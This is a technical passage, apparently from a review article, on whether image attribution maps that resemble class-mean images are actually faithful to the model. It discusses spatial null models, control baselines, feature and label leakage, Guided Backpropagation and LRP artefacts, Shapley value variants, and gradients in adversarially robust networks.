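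The usual significance test for a correlation treats every pixel as a separate observation. But neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a smooth image contains far fewer independent observations than pixels. According to *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (2024), the resulting p-values are spuriously low, and statisticians have known about this problem for over a century.

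The standard deviation of 0.03 given earlier for chance correlations assumed 1,024 independent pixels. If we blur two unrelated images of that size with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the standard deviation of their correlation rises to about 0.15, as if each image had about 45 independent pixels. A test that assumes all 1,024 pixels are independent would then give a correlation of 0.30 a p-value below 10⁻²⁰, although chance produces one at least that strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. With a blur of 4 pixels, the standard deviation of the correlation is nearly 0.3. Both images must be smooth for this to happen. Class means usually are, and so are Grad-CAM maps, but maps of raw pixel gradients are often noisy.

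Brain researchers have the same problem when they compare two maps of the cortex. Nearby regions resemble each other partly for biological reasons, such as gradual changes in gene expression, and partly because researchers smooth their scans. According to *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, the resemblance typically extends over tens of millimetres.

Their solution is a spatial null model, which produces many artificial maps that are as smooth as the real one but unrelated to the map it is compared with. The p-value is the share of artificial maps whose correlation with that map is at least as strong as the observed one. *Spatial null models* points out that shuffling the values at random would not work because it destroys the spatial structure.

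The most widely used version is the spin test. Researchers project the brain's surface onto a sphere, rotate the sphere by a random angle and project the values back. *Recommendations for spatial nulls*, a page that accompanies Markello and Misic's comparison of null models, credits the framework to Alexander-Bloch and colleagues (2018) and recommends it over other methods for maps at the finest resolution. Another version measures how the differences between values grow with distance (the variogram) and generates random maps with a matching variogram. *The cellular correlates and adolescent reorganisation of cortical myelination networks* does this with a tool called BrainSMASH.

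These tests are not exact. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (*The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, 2025) generated 1,000 unrelated maps at each of six levels of smoothness and applied the spin test to every pair. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive for 5% of the pairs. It did for maps generated on a sphere, but for maps generated on a brain surface the rate rose with smoothness, because projecting the surface onto a sphere distorts distances between points. Discarding the worst 77.5% of the rotations brought the rate back to about 5%, though the researchers warn that this figure may not apply elsewhere.

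Ordinary images don't lie on a sphere that can be rotated, so matching the variogram is the more natural choice for the correlation check. But a spatial null model only tests whether the map and the class mean line up better than two random smooth images would. Handwritten digits are all centred, so even a map for the wrong digit would easily pass that test. For centred images, the means of the other classes are a stricter comparison, because they share the centring and stroke width as well as the smoothness.

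### Controls

The table suggests a simple control: score each map against the mean of every class and measure how far its own class leads the others. The lead is 0.89 for the optimal weights, zero for the shared stroke, and −0.40 for the mean of B. With many classes, we can also count how often a map's own class comes first. For ten classes, this should happen about one time in ten if the map carries no information about its class. But a lead only shows that a map is specific to its class, since the mean of A leads by 0.40 and is computed without any model.

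Subtracting the grand mean takes some care, because an attribution map is not in units of brightness. Subtracting the average image from it would make no sense. We need to subtract an average of attribution maps instead. Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, do something equivalent. For each digit class, they compute Integrated Gradients of that class's probability on all images and take the covariance with the true label. If the class makes up a share p of the data, the result is proportional to

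p(1 − p) × (average map on the class − average map on all other images).

They applied this to a network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy and drew the outline of each mean digit over the result. This is the correlation check done by eye, and it provides rare direct evidence. The high scores broadly followed the outlines, but some of the highest lay outside the digit, such as in the centre of the 0 and inside the angle of the 7. Many high scores fell on pixels that are likely to differ between that digit and others, which fits the argument for a class-mean difference. Others did not, which Lelièvre and Chen take as a sign that the network also uses relationships between pixels.

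They also restrict their method to data in which a position means the same thing in every input, since a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph. The correlation check has the same limit, because the average of uncentred cat photographs is mostly a blur, and a good map of one cat need not resemble it.

Another control is to score images made without the trained model, the easiest being the raw input. In the artificial images of McClure and colleagues, a single noisy image of class A correlates at 0.41 with the class mean. The average of many such images scores 1.00, compared with 0.48 for the gradient of the optimal classifier. The averaged images still score 1.00 after we subtract the grand mean from both them and the class mean. Averaged maps can therefore get a perfect score without a model.

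An edge filter, which marks outlines in an image, is a slightly harder baseline because its output looks like many attribution maps. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) used one in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* to test other ways of evaluating maps. On 15 combinations of dataset and network, they scored uniform random noise and the output of an edge filter alongside 14 real attribution methods. A sound evaluation should rank the noise last and the edges second to last. The common deletion score, which blacks out the highest-scoring pixels and tracks the model's confidence, ranked the noise last in only 2 of the 15 cases and the edges second to last in only 3. Their own score, based on tiny changes to pixel values, ranked both correctly in all 15. Nobody seems to have run this test on the correlation check, but the shared stroke's high score in the table suggests that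 the check would often fail if it used a plain class mean.

An untrained network is the most informative baseline because it keeps the attribution method, the architecture and the input, and removes only what the network learned. If maps from the trained network score 0.60 and maps from an untrained one score 0.55, training accounts for little of the score. Randomisation tests also compare trained and untrained networks, usually by computing a rank correlation between their maps.

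Very different maps can pass all these controls. Two maps that each have a correlation of 0.60 with the same class mean can have a correlation as low as −0.28 with each other (in general, 2r² − 1, where r is each map's correlation with the class mean). Nieradzik and colleagues compared attribution maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found an average correlation between methods of 0.48 for the network ResNet-50 and 0.22 for ConvNeXt-Tiny. Two maps are guaranteed to agree as closely as the ResNet-50 maps do on average only if both have a correlation above 0.86 with the class mean.

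### Maps for the top two classes

If an attribution method gives nearly the same map for every class, a map can match the mean of its class without being specific to that class. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested for this in *CASE* on four image classifiers. They drew 1,000 validation images for each network and dataset and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the network's top-ranked class and another for its second-ranked class, then measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed on a network if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%.

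On ImageNet, the five established methods failed in 10 of the 20 combinations of method and network. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM failed on three networks each, LayerCAM on two, and Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on one each. In nine of the ten failures, the reported p-value was 1, which indicates that the overlap was usually above half, not just that the test was inconclusive. All five passed on the fourth network, DenseNet-201, but four of them failed when Williamson and colleagues took the maps from a different layer.

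The abstract of *CASE* describes the maps for different classes as nearly identical, which is more than this test can show. Two random sets of 5% of the pixels would share about 5% of their pixels, so a method with 45% overlap passes even though its maps are far from distinct. A method with 55% overlap fails even though its maps are far from identical. Some overlap is also legitimate, because when the top two classes are both birds, the evidence for each may well lie on the bird's head. A useful control for the correlation check is to make the map for the second-choice class too and compare it with the mean input of the first-choice class. If it scores about as well, the original score was not evidence about the predicted class.

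*CASE* also proposes a remedy that resembles subtracting the grand mean. The method removes the part of a class's gradient that is shared with the classes the network most often confuses with it. The resulting maps passed the overlap test on all four networks, but they were not measurably more faithful than Grad-CAM's. When Williamson and colleagues deleted the pixels ranked highest by each method, the network's confidence fell by about the same amount (0.141 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.136 for Grad-CAM).

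### Comparing models with each other

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) correlate one model's maps with another's instead of with a data average. Their method, OSCAR, looks for shortcuts, such as predicting hair colour partly from a person's gender. It needs three models: the one being audited, a baseline trained for the same task on data balanced by gender, and one trained to predict gender.

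For each model, OSCAR makes attribution maps for all test images, divides them into regions and ranks the regions by average score. A model's profile is the median rank of each region across images. From the profiles of the audited model and the gender model, OSCAR removes the part that a linear regression on the baseline's profile can predict, then correlates the remainders. This partial correlation discounts the effects of the centring, the blank borders and the attribution method, to the extent that all three models share them.

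Achara and colleagues trained the audited model on 10,000 photographs of faces, all but 50 of which showed blond women or men who weren't blond. They built similar associations between sex and disease into chest X-rays and brain scans. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the partial correlations fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, while accuracy on the worst-served group improved. There is no comparable evidence that the correlation check's score changes when a model's use of a feature changes.

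They also found that a simple classifier could predict gender almost equally well from the internal features of the audited face model and the balanced one. It ranked a random man above a random woman with probability 0.98 using the audited model's features and 0.97 using the balanced model's. Information can evidently be present in a network without having much effect on its predictions.

OSCAR's p-values have the weakness described above, because they come from shuffling the regions freely. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 computes its scores on a grid of only 49 cells at the image size used here, so when OSCAR divides an image into 256 regions, many regions get their scores from the same few cells. Correlations of 0.9 would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but weaker ones might not. The same region can also rank highly for two models that use different features within it. A model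 of hair colour and a model of gender may both rely on the hair, one using its colour and the other its length.

Achara and colleagues partly tested, in a direct way, whether the audited model uses the regions that OSCAR flagged. They weakened those regions in the model's input, and the accuracy gap between groups narrowed. Because they changed the input, this result supports the claim that the model used something in those regions.

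## How attribution methods reproduce class-typical features

An attribution map can resemble the class mean because of how the method computes it, even if the model relies on other pixels. This can happen in at least five ways, most of which would raise the correlation that the check measures. Sarpong and Commey blame such failures on people using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for, and defenders of the methods often make a similar argument. As before, correlations without a source are calculations.

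### Multiplication by the input

Gradient times input gives a blank pixel a score of zero however strongly a change there would affect the model's output, so the map can only highlight what is already in the image. Nielsen and colleagues describe the input as a model-independent filter on the gradient, which may reduce noise. Integrated Gradients also multiplies by the input when the baseline is black, and *When Explanations Lie* notes that the basic rule of LRP equals gradient times input in networks with only linear layers, rectifiers and max-pooling.

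Suppose we give a linear classifier random Gaussian weights, so that it has learned nothing, and show it a noise-free image of class A from the artificial data of McClure and colleagues. If we ignore the signs of the attribution scores, as people often do when they display a map, this classifier's map still matches the class mean better than the optimal classifier's map does.

| Gradient times input, class A | With the class mean | With the class-mean difference |
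|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Random weights, absolute values | 0.79 | 0.38 |

The class-mean difference ranks the two maps correctly, but the random weights still score 0.38.

If we keep the signs, random weights score about zero on average. However, we normally explain the predicted class, whose logit is usually positive. In a linear model without a bias term, the products of weights and pixel values add up to the logit. Blank pixels add nothing, so when the logit is positive, the products at the bright pixels must have a positive average. For a black-and-white image, the map then correlates positively with the image, whichever strokes the classifier uses.

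The result also depends on which pixels are zero. If we invert the artificial images, so that the squares are black on white, and flip the sign of every weight, the optimal classifier makes the same predictions from the same pixels. But A's squares now have the value zero and score zero, so the map marks only the places where A lacks the squares of B and C. Its correlation with the class mean falls from 0.66 to 0.04, while its correlation with the class-mean difference stays at 0.72.

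Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, defends multiplying by the input. She trained a linear classifier without bias terms on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For an image of a 3, nearly every pixel of the digit had a positive score for class 3. For an image of a 6, most of the digit's pixels counted against class 1. These scores add up exactly to the class score, so they describe the actual computation. A blank pixel scores zero because it contributes nothing to that sum. The map is misleading only if we take the zero to mean that ink there would not affect the class score.

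Most deep networks have bias terms, so the products of gradient and input don't add up to the class score. Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from ResNet-50 and retrained it until it recovered more than 99% of its performance. The signed maps became more accurate, but maps of absolute values hardly improved. She concluded that a useful explanation doesn't need an exact sum, which leaves less reason to multiply the gradient by the input.

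### Backpropagation that rebuilds the image

Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient computation so that a signal passes back through a rectifier only if the rectifier was active and the signal is positive. The resulting maps look much cleaner than plain gradients. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed that this is largely because the maps are copies of the image.

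Their proof uses a network with random weights that has one convolutional layer, rectifiers and a fully connected output layer. Each filter is a vector w of random Gaussian weights, and it is active on an image patch y if w·y is positive. The plain gradient adds up the active filters, each multiplied by an output weight that is as likely to be negative as positive, and the result is noise. Guided Backpropagation drops the negative output weights, which leaves a weighted average of the active filters. All of these point to the same side as y, so their other components cancel:

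average of w over filters with w·y > 0 = c√(2/π) · y/‖y‖

Here c is the standard deviation of the weights and ‖y‖ is the length of y. Each patch contributes a copy of itself. The formula depends only on the patch's direction, so a faint patch appears in the map as strongly as a bright one. A blank patch activates no filters and stays blank. The map is roughly the image with its local contrast evened out.

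*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) illustrates the idea with eight filters in two dimensions. If we space filters of length 1 evenly around a circle and point the input at 0°, the active filters could lie at ±22.5° and ±67.5°. Their sum is (2.61, 0), which points in the same direction as the input.

The copy needs many filters relative to the size of a patch, and convolutional networks have them. Nie and colleagues estimate that, with filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, an error below 0.1 requires at most on the order of 1,000 filters. In their experiments, 256 larger filters gave a recognisable picture of a cat. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters. DeconvNet, which drops negative signals but ignores whether the rectifier was active, produced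 noise in the simple network. It recovered the image when Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, because max-pooling mostly selects active units.

In a trained network, the recovery is partial. The early filters of VGG-16 respond to edges, so patches without edges tend to drop out. But the choice of patches hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The distance between the maps was far smaller for Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

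*When Explanations Lie* describes a related failure in methods that pass back only positive contributions. They include Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and LRP in one of its common settings. Suppose neuron j has activation hⱼ and feeds neuron i through the weight wᵢⱼ. These methods give j the following share of i's relevance:

max(0, wᵢⱼhⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, wᵢₖhₖ)

Each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix of such shares. The shares are never negative, and except in special cases, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1. The map then points in the same direction whichever class we start from, as with PatternNet.

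Relevance maps for different classes can converge within a few layers. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes two-thirds of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one-third to the other. We start one map from the output for class A and another from the output for class B. Their cosine similarity is 0 at the outputs, 0.80 after one layer, 0.98 after two and 0.997 after three. The map they converge to still depends on the image, because a neuron with zero activation receives no relevance.

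In tests on 200 ImageNet photographs, the methods that converge gave almost the same map for the correct class and for a random one. The structural similarity between the two maps was very close to 1 (identical), compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. Of the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT didn't converge, because it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. When the experimenters separated the two kinds of contribution, DeepLIFT converged too.

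Some variants are designed to make the maps depend on the class again. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class. *When Explanations Lie* argues that the convergence remains and that the method only displays the small difference between two nearly identical maps. Composite LRP uses the basic rule in the last layers and the positive rule in the earlier ones. On VGG-16, the last layers affect its maps only by making whole regions stronger or weaker, while the details within each region stay the same.

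A map that copies the image would score well on the correlation check, just as the raw images do, and subtracting the grand mean wouldn't prevent this. Computing a second map for another class as a control would reveal the problem, because the two maps would be nearly the same. *When Explanations Lie* suggests that few people noticed the problem because the photographs in standard datasets usually show only one class of object. It also cites earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers are more sensitive to texture than to shape, whereas these maps mostly mark contours.

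Zheng and colleagues defend such maps, even though they extend the recovery result to LRP, Deep Taylor Decomposition and RectGrad, a method that discards weak contributions, without requiring Gaussian weights. They conclude that a map shows the input information that the network used in its decision, and that we shouldn't read it as a score for each pixel. They note that these methods have helped to find spurious correlations and do well when researchers delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure the change in the prediction.

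This reply is reasonable for a trained network, since its filters determine which patches pass through. It fits the random network less well, because changing almost any pixel there can change the output, yet the map still leaves blank areas blank. If the last layers of a network did not use a patch that the early layers had passed on, these methods would probably still highlight it. *When Explanations Lie* accepts that this may not matter for some tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local detail is predictive and the scan contains little conflicting evidence.

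### Conditional and interventional Shapley values

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example of a Shapley value that credits an unused feature. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always have the same value.

Conditional Shapley values, which Chen and colleagues call true to the data, fill in the unknown features based on the known ones. Interventional Shapley values, which they call true to the model, fill in the unknown features independently of the known ones. For the input (1, 1), the two methods give these expected outputs.

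| Known features | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional column, x₂ raises the expected output by 1/2 if we add it first and by 0 if we add it second. It gets the average, 1/4, and x₁ also gets 1/4. In the interventional column, x₂ never changes the expected output, so it gets 0 and x₁ gets 1/2. Both pairs add up to 1/2, the difference between this output and the average output.

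Conditional values score higher than interventional values on the correlation check. In the earlier example with two copies of the label, the conditional values credit both copies and score 1.00 against the class-mean difference, while the interventional values credit only the copy that the model uses and score 0.50. The gap widens with more copies. Suppose nine pixels of a 1,024-pixel image always share the same value, no other pixel differs between the classes, and the model uses one of the nine. The conditional map covers all nine and scores 1.00, while the interventional map scores 0.33.

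An irrelevant feature is supposed to get a Shapley value of zero. Janzing and colleagues explain that this guarantee applies to the table of expected outputs, not to the model. Knowing x₂ changes the expected output in the conditional column, so its nonzero Shapley value doesn't contradict the guarantee.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional values on causal grounds. The model receives only a number in the age field, and we can change that number without changing the person's actual age. The other inputs then keep their usual joint distribution. This is the interventional rule, and it requires no knowledge of how the features cause each other in the world. The theory behind SHAP, a popular software package, uses conditional expectations, but the software approximated them with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity to compute,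 and they warn other researchers against trying to correct it.

Chen and colleagues' defence of values that are true to the data applies here, since a biologist may want to find every copy of a signal. *Causal Shapley Values* raises the further objection that changing one feature in the real world may change others. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ to 1 also changes the output, so the causal Shapley value of x₂ is 1/4. The method can split this value into direct and indirect effects, and here all of it is indirect. If x₁ causes x₂ instead, the value of x₂ is zero. The data look identical in both cases, so the correlation check can't show which answer is right.

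### Explainers trained to select features

Some explainers are trained networks. A selector receives the whole image and keeps a few pixels, and a predictor predicts the class from those pixels alone. Training adjusts both to make the predictor more accurate, so the selector can infer the class from the whole image and encode it in the choice of pixels. This problem is called label leakage, and *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) addresses it.

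In the ten-pixel images from earlier, pixels 5 to 8 form the stroke that classes A and B share. Suppose the selector keeps only pixel 5 for class A and only pixel 6 for class B. The predictor then receives one bright pixel and classifies every image correctly from that pixel's position, although both pixels are equally bright in both classes. The map for class A, which marks only pixel 5, has a correlation of 0.33 with the mean of A and zero with the class-mean difference. In this case, comparing the map with the class-mean difference, the better reference image, exposes the problem.

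Another selector might keep every pixel that is bright in the class mean. Its map would have a correlation of 1.00 with the class mean and 0.45 with the class-mean difference, the same as a copy of the class mean. The predictor would be perfectly accurate with either selector, so we couldn't infer from its accuracy which code the pair had learned. We also couldn't infer from a high score on the correlation check which pixels matter to the model we wanted to explain.

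A predictor trained on randomly chosen pixels would make a better test because it could not have learned the code. It would have to guess if it were given only a bright pixel 5. The example shows that label leakage is possible, but not that it is common in practice.

### Feature leakage and the DiffROAR test

The plain gradient can highlight places where an image has no evidence for its class, even though it doesn't multiply by the input, alter the backward pass or fill in missing features. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used a four-step test called DiffROAR to check the common assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction.

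1. Train a network, and rank the pixels of each image by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make one copy of the dataset with only the top k% of pixels in each image and another with only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the test accuracy for the top pixels.

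A positive score means that the top pixels are more informative, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images with most pixels missing. When Shah and colleagues skipped this step, the results varied between architectures.

The study compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to cause mistakes so that they become robust to small changes. ImageNet-10 is a set of 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes.

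| Data and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), fully connected | Positive | Positive and higher |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST), fully connected | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), ResNet-50 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below 40% | Positive |

For the two sets of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients were therefore more useful to a new network than those with the largest. Three other convolutional architectures gave similar results. At k = 20%, their scores were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points with standard training and about 15 points after adversarial training.

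But a negative score doesn't prove that the gradient is wrong about the model. In the heartbeat example, the suppressor has the larger weight and ranks first, but on its own it predicts the class no better than guessing, while the other feature reaches 63% accuracy. DiffROAR would give this ranking −13 percentage points, although the gradient describes the model exactly. The test measures how well the remaining pixels predict the label, which is closer to their association with the class than to the model's use of them. The pattern of deleted pixels also depends on the image, so a retrained network might predict the class from the pattern itself, as in label leakage.

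Shah and colleagues note two further limits of the test. It relies on a retrained network learning the same features as the original. It also can't evaluate rankings on data in which every feature carries the same information, because no ranking is then better than another.

### BlockMNIST

To avoid relying on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew where the evidence for the class was. Each image in the dataset, BlockMNIST, consists of two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, stacked vertically in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same figure in every image, a square with two diagonals.

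Both standard and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, with digit-like shapes in the null block, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient in one image also showed where the digit appeared in other images, which they called feature leakage. They tested this with BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always on top. There, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the digit and not the null block. Networks trained on this dataset were right only about 55% of the time when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned the digit's position as well as its appearance.

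The comparison between the two datasets is good evidence because they differ only in whether the digit moves. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits. They also ruled out the random starting weights as the cause, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than those before it and had no correlation with them.

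Five other methods leaked on standard networks: Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and occlusion (which covers patches and records the change in the output). For some images, LRP on ResNet-18 highlighted only the null block. LRP also marked the null block on BlockMNIST-Top and on adversarially trained networks, where the other methods didn't, so its failure probably has an additional cause.

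In one sense the leaked gradient is correct. A non-zero gradient in the null block means that changing those pixels would change the output, so by our definition the network uses them. It has to, because the digit could have been there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient reflects such hypothetical changes and that this seems natural in hindsight. They object because people use attribution maps to find the evidence in a particular image. Someone who saw the null block highlighted might conclude that the square with diagonals had influenced the prediction.

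### Why a leaked gradient looks like a class average

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. An input consists of d blocks. The label y is +1 or −1, and one block j, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal:

x = [ηg₁, ηg₂, …, yu* + ηgⱼ, …, ηg_d]

The vector u* is a fixed pattern of length 1, each g is random noise from the unit ball, and η sets the strength of the noise. The second half of the blocks never contains a signal.

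The theorem covers an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and η below 1/(10d). If training converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, one with the largest possible gap between the two classes. Shah and colleagues show that one such classifier has a gradient that is the same size in every block of the first half and zero in the second half, so the gradient can't show which block contains the signal in a given input.

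Their proof also shows that the gradient for every input is a multiple of the vector z, which has u* in each block of the first half and zeros elsewhere. In class +1, each block of the first half contains u* in a fraction 2/d of the inputs, and the noise averages to zero, so the class mean is (2/d)z. The gradient of the score for class +1 is a positive multiple of z, so its correlation with the class mean is exactly 1.00.

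The gradient map matches the class average because both combine information from the whole dataset. The average contains the signal at every position where it occurs in some image, and the network needs weights at all of those positions to recognise it. When we compute the gradient for one image, the weights for the other positions are still active, so the map shows them too. In BlockMNIST, the class-mean difference likewise has a faint digit pattern in both blocks, and so does a leaked gradient. A map with the same pattern only in the correct block would have a cosine similarity of just 0.71 with the class-mean difference.

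Shah and colleagues trained networks on a simplified dataset with ten numbers per input. One of the first five numbers is +1 or −1, and the rest are zero. The standard network's gradient gave equal weight to all five positions in every input. An adversarially trained network's gradient highlighted only the position that held the signal. Shah and colleagues could explain the second result only by assuming that the adversarially trained classifier has a particular form, an assumption they conjectured but could not prove.

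| Gradient for class +1 | One input | Average over the class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The table gives the correlation of each gradient with the class mean. On single inputs, the map that locates the signal scores far lower than the one that doesn't. After averaging, the scores no longer distinguish the two maps. Each gradient is accurate for its own network, so the difference in scores doesn't reflect a difference in faithfulness.

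Multiplying by the input would fix the standard network's map in this small example. Four of the five input positions are zero, so only the signal would remain, and the correlation with the class mean would fall from 1.00 to 0.33. But in BlockMNIST the null block isn't blank, so the multiplication leaves the block's lines in the map. Integrated Gradients and LRP both multiply by the input, and both highlighted the null block.

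## Models whose gradients do point towards class averages

In some networks, the gradient resembles the predicted class because of what the network has learned. Most of these networks were trained to resist attacks on their inputs. The researchers who studied them mostly judged the gradients by eye or compared them with generative models, so we have to infer what their findings mean for the correlation check. Cosines and correlations without a source are again calculations.

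### Perceptually aligned gradients

Suppose we repeatedly change a photograph's pixels in the direction of the gradient of one class's score. The photograph begins to look like that class if the network was adversarially trained, whereas an ordinary network's gradients only make it grainy. Researchers say that adversarially trained networks have perceptually aligned gradients.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for the same property in networks made robust by randomised smoothing. This technique replaces a network's output f(x) with its average over noisy copies of the input:

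f̂(x) = average of f(x + ε), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

They smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with σ = 0.5 and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. The altered photographs took on recognisable features of the target class. With σ = 1, the changes tended to form a single object, while with σ = 0.25 they were scattered across the image.

The evidence consists of pictures, with no measurement of how closely they resemble class averages. Kaur and colleagues also generated images starting from random draws from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the target class. These draws already reflected the class's mean and covariance, so some of the resemblance was there from the start. The altered photographs are better evidence because they started from randomly chosen images.

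### Why robust training turns the gradient

A linear classifier shows how robustness can bring the gradient closer to the class-mean difference. Take the earlier example of two pixels with noise variance 1, noise correlation 0.8 and a class-mean difference of (2, 1). An attacker who can move each input by a distance ε does the most damage by moving it directly against the weights w, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖. The linear classifier with the highest accuracy under this attack has weights proportional to

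(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where λ is zero without an attack and grows with ε. The term λI has the same effect as extra independent noise in every pixel. It makes the correlated noise matter less, so the weights turn towards the class-mean difference.

| Attack size ε | Weights, up to scale | Accuracy without an attack | Cosine with the class-mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | 87% | 0.60 |
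| 0.375 | (1, 0) | 84% | 0.89 |
| 0.74 | (3, 1) | 82% | 0.99 |

Under an attack of size 0.375, the weights (1, 0) reach 73% accuracy, while the original weights reach only 69%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proves a related result, that for two Gaussian classes robust training can reduce the largest possible angle between the gradient and the line joining the class means. A high score on the correlation check would be justified here, because the model's weights really have changed.

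There is also a geometric reason. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of a flat decision boundary, their distances from it add up to

‖x₁ − x₂‖ cos α,

where α is the angle between the gradient and the line joining the inputs. Both inputs can be far from the boundary only if the gradient points roughly from one to the other. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) derives a similar relationship for networks that are approximately linear near the inputs. Over all pairs of inputs from two classes, the joining lines average to the class-mean difference. A curved boundary depends mostly on nearby pairs, though, and their average can point elsewhere.

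### Off-manifold robustness

Natural photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, often called the data manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain aligned gradients by how a model responds to changes that leave this manifold. If we add a little Gaussian noise to an input, the model's output changes by an average squared amount of

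σ²‖∇f‖² = σ²‖∇f along the manifold‖² + σ²‖∇f off the manifold‖².

If a model barely responds to off-manifold noise, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the manifold. Following that gradient changes one plausible image into another.

Robust training often penalises the length of the gradient, directly or indirectly. A classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to separate the classes, but it can lose its off-manifold sensitivity without misclassifying any natural image. In the earlier example with two copies of the label, the shortest weight vector that classifies perfectly is split equally between the copies, so a small penalty on the gradient selects the model that uses both. Its map, (½, ½, 0), correctly shows that it uses both copies and has a correlation of 1.00 with the class-mean difference.

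Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. As training put more weight on robustness, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first. Beyond a certain point, sensitivity to noise along the manifold fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

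They compared the gradients with the score, ∇ log p(x | y), which is the direction that makes an image more probable for its class. The similarity peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, so making a network more robust doesn't always improve the alignment. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise:

score ≈ (D(x, σ) − x) / σ².

An ideal denoiser D returns an average of the class's images, weighted by how likely each is to have produced the noisy image x. At very high noise levels, this average is the class mean. At moderate levels, the average depends heavily on x, so a gradient that matches the score need not resemble the class mean. The similarity measure also compared activations from another network, AlexNet, instead of pixel values.

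Matching the best classifier is also different from matching the class-mean difference. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) argues, under a first-order approximation, that adversarial training encourages a model's gradient to align with the gradient of the true label probabilities. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the true label probabilities points along (2, −1), but training against larger attacks turns the weights away from that direction.

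The best possible classifier can have a nonzero gradient on distractors, the parts of an input that are independent of the label. In the heartbeat example, the second sensor is independent of the label, yet the best classifier gives it a weight of −3. Srinivas and colleagues state a theorem that this gradient is zero, but the theorem needs the further condition that a distractor carries no information about the noise in the signal.

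The condition seems to hold in a test by Srinivas and colleagues, which added the letter A to handwritten digits as a distractor. A robust network was far less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger than in a standard network. This fits the BlockMNIST experiments, in which adversarial training removed feature leakage. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rigorously explain why robust training produces off-manifold robustness.

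### Training gradients towards class means

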